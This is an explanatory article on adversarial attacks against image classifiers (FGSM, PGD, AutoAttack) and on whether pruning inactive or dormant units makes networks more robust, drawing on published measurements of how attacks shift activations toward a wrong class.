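# Adversarial perturbations in image classifiers and the pruning of inactive units as a defence

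## Image classifiers, adversarial perturbations and inactive units

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a neural network misclassify it. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. One of the many proposed defences is to remove the parts of a trained network that ordinary images rarely activate. In theory, each of these parts gives an attacker another way to cause an error, so removing them should make the network harder to fool without making it less accurate on ordinary images. Whether it does depends a good deal on the definitions of "inactive" and "harder to fool".

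### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour image. The experiments repeatedly use three standard image collections. MNIST contains grey handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, so each digit is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including ships and frogs. ImageNet has about a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

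The network sends these numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer computes

h = max(0, Wx + b)

where x is the list of numbers coming in, W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants (the biases) and h is the list going out. The function max(0, z), known as ReLU, lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, called it the most widely used activation function of the time. It is also the reason why part of a network can output exactly zero, rather than merely something small. The last layer skips the ReLU and outputs one score per class; these scores are the logits. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the class with the largest logit becomes the label.

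Training sets the weights and biases, written together as θ, by lowering a loss L(θ, x, y), where y is the correct label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. It is near zero when the network is confident in the correct label and large when it is confident in a wrong one.

A *unit* is either a neuron in a fully connected layer or a channel in a convolutional layer. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and outputs a single number. A channel comes from a filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image or the previous layer's output and computes a weighted sum with the same weights at each position, producing a map of numbers. A unit's *activation* is the number or map it outputs for a given image.

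Single units may not be the natural parts of a network. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the images that most strongly activated one unit with those that most strongly activated random mixtures of units from the same layer. Both sets looked equally coherent, and the researchers concluded that the information sits in the layer's activations as a whole. Pruning single units is therefore convenient but perhaps arbitrary.

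### Adversarial examples

Take an image x that the network correctly labels y. An adversarial example is an image x + δ such that

An adversarial perturbation of an image x with label y is a change δ to its pixel values that makes the network give x + δ a label other than y. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, is at most a set limit ε, and every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses this definition in slightly different notation. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the norm ‖·‖ determines what it limits. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, so an attacker may alter every pixel but none by more than ε. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the l0 norm counts how many pixels differ. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three perfectly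 measures what looks similar to a person. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) adopts a common budget for CIFAR-10 of 8/255 in the l∞ norm, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale on which image files store brightness.

Szegedy and colleagues found the first such examples for deep networks by treating the search as an optimisation problem. Given an image and a wrong label, they looked for the shortest δ, in Euclidean length, that would produce that label. Because an exact solution is impractical for a deep network, they used a standard optimiser (box-constrained L-BFGS) to minimise a weighted sum of the length of δ and the loss on the wrong label, and searched for a weighting whose solution produced that label. The method worked on every sample they tried. They made AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, label a series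 of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" through changes that are hard to see.

The direction of a perturbation affects accuracy far more than its size. On MNIST, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy down to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a much cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

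x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. FGSM keeps only the plus or minus sign and shifts every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this one step made a deep network of a type that misreads about 1% of ordinary digits misread 89.4% of the altered ones. (A quarter of the brightness range sounds like a lot, but MNIST images are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them.)

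Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller step size α. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where Π is a projection: whenever a step carries the image outside the budget, Π moves it back to the nearest allowed image. For the l∞ norm that just means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. The attack often starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and got final losses that clustered tightly, from which they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better.

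Croce and Hein traced failures of the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, either of which can make a network look more robust than it is. To address this, they proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance: two improved versions of PGD with different losses, the gradient-based attack FAB, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

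The Carlini-Wagner attacks instead minimise the size of δ together with a term that is lower when a wrong class has the highest logit. They can also require that logit to exceed the others by a margin, which the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* treats as a minimum level of confidence in the wrong answer.

### What the attacker knows, and how to keep score

An attack also needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. FGSM and PGD are normally white-box attacks because they need the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the labels or confidence scores. An attacker without the target's gradient can use a transfer attack, which means computing adversarial examples on a substitute network and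 trying them on the target.

Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another, but much less reliably than they fool the first. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of identical design on separate halves of the MNIST training set. Examples that fooled the first network every time raised the second's error to only 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that strength. Small margins partly explain the difficulty. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that an example that only just crosses into the wrong class can return to its original class after any further slight change.

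An attacker who computes a perturbation against the original network and uses it on the pruned one is making a transfer attack. The pruned network may resist that attack but still misclassify images if the attacker computes new perturbations against the pruned network.

Two scores summarise a classifier's performance. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a particular attack and perturbation budget, and the figure means little unless both are stated. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on perturbed images, a method called adversarial training. The same network scored 46% against their strongest white-box attacks but more than 64% against black-box and transfer attacks.

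Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound, because a better attack may succeed on images where this one failed. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5% before Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on 100% of images. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, with a drop of more than 10% for 13 models. They propose AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not a definitive one. It is still the usual test. Yu and colleagues call it the community standard, and the public leaderboard RobustBench reports accuracy under AutoAttack for each model it lists. RobustBench covered more than 120 defended models when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack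 Ensembles* (2022) described it.

### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a trained network, mostly to save memory and computing time. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, leaving each layer its original size with zeros in place of the removed weights. Structured pruning removes whole groups of weights. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) gives nodes and entire layers as examples; in a convolutional layer, the group is usually a filter and its channel. Deleting a unit also deletes the weights that connect it to the next layer.

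In practice the deletion is often a multiplication by zero. A mask is a list of zeros and ones, and pruning units with a mask m changes the layer to

h = m · max(0, Wx + b)

with the multiplication done entry by entry. The same trick works on single weights, and *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) describes it as the normal way to do unstructured pruning in small and medium models.

Pruning methods use a score to choose which weights to set to zero. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) lists the common scores: the absolute size of a weight, a trained importance coefficient, or a contribution to activations or gradients. Some methods prune all at once and others over several rounds. Many then fine-tune the network, training the remaining weights further to recover lost accuracy. Because fine-tuning changes all the remaining weights, it is hard to tell whether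 a pruned and fine-tuned network resists attacks better because units were removed.

### Three ways to be inactive

A unit is inactive, loosely speaking, if its output on clean images is zero or close to it. That covers three different situations.

A *dead* unit outputs zero on every image in a given dataset. Deleting it cannot change the network's output on those images, because the next layer was already receiving a zero from it. A *dormant* unit outputs zero or close to it on most clean images, but some input can activate it. A unit can be both dead and dormant, since one that outputs zero on all 10,000 images of a test set may still activate on an image that an attacker constructs.

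A *locally dead* unit outputs zero for every image within the perturbation budget of a given image. Suppose that a unit's weighted input on some photograph is −3. If no perturbation within the budget can raise that input by more than 2, the unit is locally dead and the attacker cannot use it. If some perturbation can raise it by 4, the unit still outputs zero on the clean photograph, but the attacker can activate it. A unit can be locally dead around one photograph and active on another.

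Measurements of activity usually capture only behaviour on clean images. The simplest is mean activation, the average of a unit's output over a set of images and, for a channel, over all positions in its map. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, proposed counting zeros instead. Their average percentage of zeros (APoZ) for a unit is

APoZ = (number of zeros in the unit's output over all images) / (N × M)

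where N is the number of images and M is the number of positions in the unit's map (1 for a neuron). *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) sets this beside methods that use the variance or the entropy of a channel's map.

APoZ and mean activation can rank neurons differently. A neuron that outputs 50 on one image in a hundred and zero on the rest has the same mean activation, 0.5, as a neuron that outputs 0.5 on every image, but its APoZ is 99% and the other's is zero. Pruning by APoZ would remove the first neuron, even though it can produce a large output.

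Hu and colleagues measured the average percentage of zeros (APoZ) in each unit's output for VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Layer averages ranged from 31% in the second convolutional layer to 93% in the last one. They found 631 units with an APoZ above 90%, and argued that such units are redundant and that a network can do without them and remain as accurate.

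The paper's figures support this only with fine-tuning. The first round of pruning removed 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer and 619 of the 4,096 neurons in the first fully connected layer. Accuracy fell from 68.36% to 64.09%, then rose to 71.17% after fine-tuning. If all those units had been dead on the test images, removing them would not have changed accuracy, so at least some were dormant units that helped classify the images that activated them. The final gain is also hard to attribute to pruning alone, because the untrimmed network apparently received no extra training for comparison.

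Inactive units can also reappear when a smaller network is trained from scratch. Hu and colleagues trimmed a layer of LeNet, a small MNIST network, from 500 neurons to 426 and fine-tuned the network, after which no neuron in the layer had more than 90% zero outputs. But when they trained a network with 420 neurons in that layer from scratch, it had 40 such neurons, compared with 33 in the original.

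The case for pruning as a defence depends on robust accuracy as well as clean accuracy. The claim is that removing units that the network does not need to classify clean images leaves clean accuracy intact and raises robust accuracy. Testing this requires comparing the network before and after pruning at the same budget ε, with the attack recomputed against the pruned network.

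## How a small perturbation changes activations, and which units it changes

Removing inactive units can only stop an attack that uses them. A perturbation could activate units that output zero on clean images, or it could change the outputs of units that the network regularly uses. Researchers have compared the activations that clean and attacked images produce in several trained networks, and most of their findings suggest that perturbations change the units in regular use.

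### The shift in a single unit

A perturbation δ changes a unit's weighted input, w · x + b, by w · δ. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε gets the largest increase by raising every pixel that has a positive weight and lowering every pixel that has a negative one, each by the full ε. In the account that Goodfellow and colleagues gave, this perturbation is δ = ε · sign(w), and the weighted input rises by

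w · δ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

The sum in brackets is the l1 norm of w. If the n weights have an average size of m, the rise is εmn. The change to each pixel stays at ε however large the image is, but the rise in the weighted input grows with the number of pixels. (A pixel already at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, so the true rise is a little smaller.)

Take a neuron that reads all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image through weights of size 0.02, some positive and some negative. At the common budget of ε = 8/255, the attacker can shift its weighted input by

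3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.93

If the attacker chooses plus or minus at random for each pixel, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is

√3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 0.035

Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount, but the attacker's shifts the neuron's weighted input 55 times as far. Suppose the clean pixels are all around 0.5 and the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image. The clean weighted input would then typically be about 0.55, less than a third of the attacker's shift. A neuron that has learned to respond to something in the image would start from a larger value, which would be harder to cancel.

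Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should ignore changes of 1/255 of the brightness range, because an 8-bit image file discards any finer difference. But in the example above, a change of 1/255 per pixel shifts the neuron by 0.24.

The same arithmetic explains why training on random noise gives little protection. Random noise almost never points in a harmful direction, so even a large amount of it includes few of the perturbations that cause errors. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, on MNIST digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

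Models with no hidden layers are vulnerable too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a single weighted sum followed by a squashing function, to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of attacked digits at ε = 0.25. FGSM is exact for this model, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget increases the loss more.

High-dimensional input does not by itself make a linear classifier vulnerable to small perturbations. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that a small perturbation can change the label if |w · x| is much smaller than the length of w, meaning that the image lies close to the decision boundary. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the attacker can shift the weighted input by at most ε‖w‖₁, so the label cannot change when |w · x + b| is larger than that. With the weights above, the maximum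 shift is 1.93, so any image with a weighted input of 3 would keep its label. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that some linear classifiers do not suffer from adversarial examples in experiments, and counts this as a limitation of the linear account. The account shows how tiny changes can add up to a large one, but whether they do in a given model depends on its weights and margins.

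The example also exaggerates the shift in the first layer of a convolutional network. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image takes only 27 input values at each position, so with weights of 0.02 the attacker can shift its weighted input by at most 0.017. Large shifts in these networks have to build up over many layers.

### Through the ReLU and into the next layer

The next layer's input from a unit depends on whether the unit's value is above or below zero before and after the shift. The table shows four units, each shifted up or down by 1.93.

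| Clean weighted input | Shift | Attacked weighted input | Activation, clean to attacked | Change passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | +1.93 | 4.43 | 2.50 to 4.43 | +1.93 |
| 1.00 | −1.93 | −0.93 | 1.00 to 0 | −1.00 |
| −1.00 | +1.93 | 0.93 | 0 to 0.93 | +0.93 |
| −3.00 | +1.93 | −1.07 | 0 to 0 | 0 |

The unit that starts at 2.50 passes on the whole shift. The unit that starts at −1.00 is inactive on the clean image and switches on, but more than half of the shift goes into bringing it to zero. The unit that starts at −3.00 is locally dead if the budget allows a shift of at most 1.93. An active unit is therefore an easier target, because the whole shift reaches the next layer, while an inactive unit blocks some or all of it.

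The next layer multiplies each of these changes by a weight and adds the results. One perturbation cannot be the worst case for every unit at once, so an attacker who wants a large total has to accept a smaller change in some units than they could otherwise get. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the output scores are similar, in that usually no single perturbation lines up with the weights of every class.

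Suppose that the next layer adds up 100 active neurons like the one in the example, with equal weights, and that the signs of the neurons' own input weights are unrelated. A perturbation designed for one of these neurons shifts it by 1.93 and acts on the other 99 like random noise. If the attacker instead moves each pixel in the direction that pushes a majority of the 100 neurons the intended way, each neuron shifts by only about 0.15. But nearly all of them shift that way, so the total shift is about 15, eight times the shift from targeting one neuron.

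The efficient attack makes small changes to many units. A shift of 0.15 can switch on an inactive unit only if its weighted input was already within 0.15 of zero.

### How many units switch

As long as no unit switches on or off, a ReLU network is exactly linear. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, build on this with what they call a "locally linear" model. Convolutions and average pooling are linear operations, while each ReLU acts as an on-off switch and max-pooling as a switch that selects one of several inputs. For a given image x, with every switch in its position, the whole network reduces to a single list of weights, and an output can be written as w_eq(x) · x. For a network with one hidden layer, and leaving the biases aside,

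w_eq(x) = Wᵀ(s · v)

Here W holds the first layer's weights, and v holds the weights that connect the units to the output. The list s has a 1 for each unit that is on for this image and a 0 for each unit that is off. It has the same form as a pruning mask, except that the image determines its entries. The product s · v is entry by entry. While s stays the same, an attacker can change the output by at most ε‖w_eq(x)‖₁, the same formula as for a single neuron.

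Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that small perturbations flip relatively few switches, so w_eq(x + δ) is close to w_eq(x). They describe a range of budgets, small relative to the signal in the image, for which the fraction of ReLUs that flip stays small. An attack they derived from the model outperformed FGSM on MNIST, which is some evidence that the approximation is good. But the approximation must get worse as ε grows, and the budgets described as "small" in this literature vary widely. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

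An inactive unit has a 0 in s, so its weights contribute nothing to w_eq or the gradient. FGSM uses the gradient at the clean image, so it can switch on such units only as a side effect. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can use a unit's weights once an earlier step has switched the unit on, but that earlier step was computed from units that were already active. The same holds at each position of a convolutional channel, so the channel contributes to the gradient wherever it is active in the image.

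The few units that do switch could still have a large effect. They might have large weights in the next layer, and their effects could multiply over many layers. Testing this requires measuring activations inside attacked networks.

### Units of the true class and of the wrong one

An attack can flip a label by lowering the true class's score, raising another class's score, or both. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured the two effects separately. They generated adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs with four attacks on two networks, ResNet-101 and Inception-v3, and divided each image into a grid. They removed the perturbation from one grid region at a time and recorded how far the true class's logit recovered and how far the wrong class's logit fell. They labelled a region as mainly suppressing the true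 class or mainly promoting the wrong one if that effect was more than twice the other.

Both kinds occurred. When an attack made the classifier label a badger as a "computer", the changes in most regions of the image mainly promoted the wrong class. Promotion can matter a lot. When Xu and colleagues restricted an attack that changed the label "flatworm" to "knot" to the part of the photograph that mattered most for "flatworm", the attack needed much larger changes, with a peak distortion of 1.2 instead of 0.25.

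They also looked at single channels in a ResNet-152 under PGD, using network dissection. This technique compares the image regions where a channel responds most strongly with hand-made labels for colours, textures, objects and so on, and so identifies some channels as detectors of, for example, lamps or beaches. When an attack changed the classification of an image from table lamp to studio couch, lamp channels in a late layer responded less and sofa channels responded more. When an attack changed airliner to seashore, airplane channels responded less and beach channels responded more. A channel for the colour blue responded to both the original and the attacked airliner image, presumably because sky and sea are both blue.

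Xu and colleagues also ran a statistical test. They ranked the channels in four layers by how much the attack changed their strongest responses, took between 10 and 100 from the top of each list, and compared them with channels drawn at random. In most cases the disturbed channels matched human-labelled concepts significantly better (p < 0.05), most clearly in the deep layers. The channels that attacks disturb most are thus more likely than others to respond to a recognisable concept in clean images. The measure registers only whether a response crosses a high threshold, so a channel that rises from zero to a modest value may not count.

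In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) measured the exchange between classes. They ranked units by their importance to each CIFAR-10 class, in one version by how much the class's logit drops on average when the unit is masked. They then ran a 50-step PGD attack on five networks and measured the average change in activation as a percentage of the clean value. They did this for the most important units of each class and for the units that were not among the most important for any class. The table gives their results for successful attacks and labels each network by its training method.

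| Network | Units of the true class | Units of the predicted class | Units of other classes | Units important to no class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | −17.8% | +15.8% | −0.7% | −0.4% |
| NuAT | −62.7% | +56.9% | −1.4% | −2.0% |
| OAAT | −21.5% | +20.3% | −0.3% | 0.0% |
| DAJAT | −44.8% | +46.6% | +0.9% | +0.6% |
| TRADES-AWP | −19.8% | +23.3% | +2.8% | +0.5% |
| Average | −33.3% | +32.6% | +0.2% | −0.2% |

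When attacks succeeded, activations fell in the true class's units and rose in the predicted class's units, while other units barely changed. When attacks failed, the true class's units fell even further on average, by 48%. The units of other classes also fell slightly on average, by 4.5%, though they rose in two of the five networks. Apparently, suppressing the true class's units is not enough to change the label, and a successful attack must also increase the activations of another class's units. This comparison is only suggestive, because images that resist attack may differ from the others to begin with.

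The last column, which covers units important to no class, is the most relevant to pruning. If attacks commonly switched on large numbers of idle units, the average activation of this group should rise by a large percentage, because its starting value is small. It changed by no more than about 2% in any of the networks, which is fairly strong evidence that attacks don't commonly do this. However, a unit important to no class may still be active, and increases in some units could cancel decreases in others. A more serious limitation is that all five networks had undergone adversarial training, which changes how units respond to attacks, so an ordinary network might behave differently.

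### Units that normally count for little

Three sets of measurements seem at first to favour the opposite view, that attacks exploit parts of the network which clean images leave alone.

In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared a normally trained ResNet-18 with an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10. They examined the 512 channels just before the last layer, whose outputs the network averages over all positions and then combines into class scores. Activity in a channel raises the airplane score if the channel's weight for "airplane" is positive, and lowers it if the weight is negative. For one class at a time, Yan and colleagues sorted the channels by this weight and plotted each channel's average activation and the share of the class's images that activated it. They counted a channel as activated if its activation exceeded 1% of the largest activation of any channel.

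In the normally trained network, which misclassified every image under a 20-step PGD attack, clean images activated the positively weighted channels strongly and often, while attacked images amplified the negatively weighted ones. Activations on clean and attacked images were much more similar in the adversarially trained network, which had 46.6% robust accuracy, though about 150 of the negatively weighted channels were still far more active under attack.

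Adversarial training protected some classes better than others. Robust accuracy was 69.0% for automobiles, where the most active channels also had the largest weights. It was 16.7% for cats, where the most active channels ranked roughly 26th to 125th by weight.

Yan and colleagues also cite Bai and colleagues (2021), who found that adversarial images activate channels more uniformly than clean images do. If channels that rarely fire on clean images fire more often under attack, this is the best evidence in this group that attacks activate idle units.

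The plots do not settle the matter because they show one class at a time, and a channel that rarely activates on airplanes may activate often on ships. A negative weight for "airplane" is what one would expect of a channel that detects something else. For the adversarially trained network, Yan and colleagues report activation frequencies above 0.4 for the channels ranked 300th to 512th for "airplane", which is far too active for dead units.

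The measurements by Chen, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Fight Perturbations with Perturbations*, need a similar reading. They define the influence of a unit n as

σₙ = (∂y_c/∂φₙ) · φₙ

where φₙ is the unit's output, averaged over its map, and y_c is the network's confidence in the class c that it predicts. The derivative gives the effect of a small change in the unit on that confidence, so σₙ estimates how much the unit as a whole contributes. Chen and colleagues computed it for a layer of 512 units in VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, using 500 clean CIFAR-10 images and their adversarial counterparts. Several different attacks produced the same pattern. The most influential units lost influence, the least influential gained it, and those in between hardly changed.

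The least influential units can be active. A unit that outputs zero has an influence of exactly zero, while an active unit that reduces confidence in the predicted class has a negative influence, so it ranks below inactive units. Where a layer has at least 50 units with negative influence, Chen and colleagues' bottom group, the 50 lowest-ranked units in their illustration, will therefore consist entirely of active units, and inactive units will rank higher, among the ones that hardly change. A unit's influence can rise because its output changes or because the later layers become more sensitive to it, so the size of the change in activation cannot be inferred from influence.

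Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, traced connections instead of ranking units. Their method starts at the output neuron of the predicted class and finds the smallest set of incoming connections that together supply at least half of its value. It then repeats this for each neuron those connections come from, back to the image, which gives the image's effective path. The path of a class is the union of the paths of all its correctly classified training images.

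Together, the paths for all classes covered only 13.8% of the connections in LeNet, 17.2% in VGG-16 and 22.2% in ResNet-50. In LeNet, the overlap between two digits' paths (the connections in both divided by the connections in either) averaged around 0.5. It was highest, at 0.6, for 5 and 8, which look alike, and lowest for the digit 1.

Qiu and colleagues then measured what share of an image's path lies within the path of the class the network predicts. For clean MNIST test images in LeNet, the share was almost always 1. For adversarial images from five attacks, including FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, it was mostly lower. The share also dropped in AlexNet on ImageNet, with the largest drop around the boundary between the convolutional and fully connected layers. They conclude that attacks "modify the normally inactive path".

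In that phrase, "inactive" means outside the usual path of the predicted class, not zero output on clean images. When an adversarial image is classified as a 3, its path may include a connection that no clean 3 relied on but that clean 8s rely on constantly. Their second comparison suggests this is often so. When they traced the path back from the network's second choice of class, adversarial images fitted that class's usual path better than clean images fitted the usual path of their own second choice. Their explanation is that the second choice for an adversarial image is often its true class, whose usual path is still partly in use.

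### Towards the usual activations of the wrong class

If attacks worked mainly by switching on units that no class uses, an attacked image should produce a pattern of activations unlike that of any class. If they worked through units that another class normally uses, the pattern should move towards that class.

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, tested this on a large scale. They made 500,000 adversarial images from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, ten for each, and chose as targets the ten classes that the networks considered least likely. The attack optimised each image against AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together. For each network they took the activations of the last convolutional layer and computed two ratios:

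r₁ = (distance from the attacked image to clean images of its true class) / (distance among clean images of that class)

r₂ = (distance from the attacked image to clean images of the target class) / (distance from clean images of the true class to clean images of the target class)

These are all average Euclidean distances. Both ratios would be about 1 if the attack didn't change the activations. The average r₁ was 1.07 for AlexNet, 1.26 for VGG-16 and 1.34 for ResNet-18, and the average r₂ was 0.80, 0.73 and 0.76, respectively. The attack thus moved the images' activations away from their own class and made them 20% to 27% closer to the target class than those of ordinary images from their own class. The activations still didn't reach those of the target class, so some of the activity may also be unusual.

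The behaviour of single units fits this. Dong and colleagues found a channel in VGG-16 that responds to birds' heads in clean photographs. Attacks that aim for the label "bird" activate this channel. Among adversarial images, it responded to pictures of all sorts of objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds, but not to pictures of actual birds.

Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas (2020), in *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve …*, found the same movement in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. They used the JSMA attack, which changes selected pixels that matter most to the target class. They averaged the activations of clean images in each class to get a centre for that class, then measured how far other images lay from it. Adversarial images were closer to the centre of their target class than images of other classes were. The pattern held when they used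 only the units most relevant to each class, and even when they used only the 20 to 40 units relevant to a class for both clean and adversarial images. It disappeared with randomly chosen units, whose activations did not separate attacked images from clean ones, or one class from another.

These results are consistent with the unusual paths that Qiu and colleagues described. An attacked image can activate the units for "dog" through connections that images of real dogs seldom activate. Its activations can therefore be closer to those of dog images without being typical of them.

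Attacks seem to work mainly through units that the network normally uses for some other class. In the adversarially trained networks that Kulkarni and Weng measured, units that were not important to any class played almost no part. Dormant units may play a larger part in normally trained networks, where Bai and colleagues found more uniform firing, but there too the activations move towards a real class. All of these networks are convolutional. Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them with a different kind of layer, mostly use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Their units therefore seldom output exactly zero, and "inactive" has to mean "below some threshold".

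An idle unit can be hard to distinguish from another class's unit, because whether a unit is active depends on the image. A unit that detects dogs may well output zero on a clean photograph of a cat. An attack that makes the network classify the cat as a dog then switches on this inactive unit, which the network needs for recognising dogs. A single unit may also serve several classes, since networks can store more features than they have units (superposition).

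Measures of activity over a whole dataset can miss a unit's role in recognising a single class. A unit that responds to only one of CIFAR-10's ten classes outputs zero on about 90% of a balanced set of images, and one that responds to only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes outputs zero on 99.9%. A method that prunes by average percentage of zeros would remove such a unit among the first. This would remove one way for an attacker to make the network predict that class, but also one way for the network to recognise real examples of it.

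## What attack surface means for a classifier

The term "attack surface" comes from software security. *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) defines it as the subset of a system's resources that an attacker can use to attack the system. These resources are the functions in the code, the channels that connect the system to the outside (such as network sockets), and stored data such as files. A function counts only if it receives data from outside or sends data out, directly or through other functions. Each resource adds to the size of the attack surface in proportion to the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort needed to access it. A function that runs with administrator rights and accepts input from anyone therefore adds far more than one that only a logged-in administrator can call.

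Deleting code reduces the attack surface only if an attacker could have reached that code. Deleting a function that outside data never reaches makes the system no safer.

An attacker reaches an image classifier through the pixels. Nearly every unit receives data from the pixels through some chain of connections, so counting all of those units as attack surface would include almost the whole network. A narrower and more useful definition counts a unit as part of the attack surface around an image if some perturbation within the perturbation budget changes its output. A locally dead unit is then outside the surface, like a function that no outside data reaches. The surface includes dormant units that some allowed perturbation can switch on and practically every unit that is already active.

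The analogy is weaker for the effect of removal. One flawed function can be enough to break into a program, so each function an engineer removes may close a separate way in. A network adds up the contributions of its units, and an efficient attack shifts many of them a little. Deleting one of 500 similar units removes only a small share of the total shift, along with whatever that unit contributed to the correct answer. The number of reachable units is therefore a poor measure of how far an attacker can move the logits.

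### Features that people do not use

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, put features in the place of functions. They compare a classifier f₁ with an "oracle" f₂, which supplies the correct labels. For photographs, the oracle is a person. Both work in two steps:

f₁(x) = c₁(g₁(x)) and f₂(x) = c₂(g₂(x))

Here g₁ turns the image into a list of features, and c₁ applies a simple rule to that list, such as a weighted sum. In a deep network, g₁ is all the layers before the last. The person's g₂ and c₂ do the same with the features people use. The two lists belong to feature spaces X₁ and X₂, each with its own distance measure, d₁ and d₂.

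An adversarial example is an image x′ that the classifier labels differently from x, although the person gives both the same label and they lie within a small distance δ₂ of each other in the person's feature space. Wang and colleagues call a classifier "strong-robust" if, for nearly all pairs of images that the person labels the same and that lie within δ₂ of each other, it also gives both the same label with probability above 1 − η, where η is a small constant.

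Their Corollary 5.1 concerns unnecessary features. It assumes that the classifier is continuous almost everywhere, which means that sufficiently small changes in its features do not change the label, except on a set of images with probability zero. It also assumes that X₁ has more dimensions than X₂ and contains it as a proper subspace, and that both distances are norms. Under these assumptions, a classifier that extracts every feature a person uses, plus at least one more, is not strong-robust, so it is open to adversarial examples however accurate it is.

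The paper illustrates this with two features. The person uses only the horizontal one, a. The classifier also uses the vertical one, b, which rises and falls with a on ordinary images. It separates the classes with a slanted line that classifies every clean image correctly. An attacker can move an image straight up or down until it crosses the line, and the person will notice nothing. Suppose the classifier computes a + b and outputs "yes" if the sum is positive. An image with a = 1 and b = 1 scores 2. If the attacker lowers b to −1.5, the score falls to −0.5 and the label changes, although a is still 1.

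Some attacks outside image classification exploit a classifier's reliance on superficial features. Wang and colleagues cite two detectors of malicious PDF files that relied on features such as whether a file had a long comment section. An attacker can add or delete comments without affecting what the malware does, and an automated search for harmless-looking variants evaded both detectors every time.

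The definition of strong-robust limits only how far the image moves in the person's features, so it lets b change by any amount. An attacker working with images has much less freedom, because b is a function of the pixels and a pixel budget limits how far it can move. If the budget lets the attacker lower b by at most 0.5, changing b alone leaves the score at 1.5 or more. A classifier can therefore fail to be strong-robust and still have high robust accuracy.

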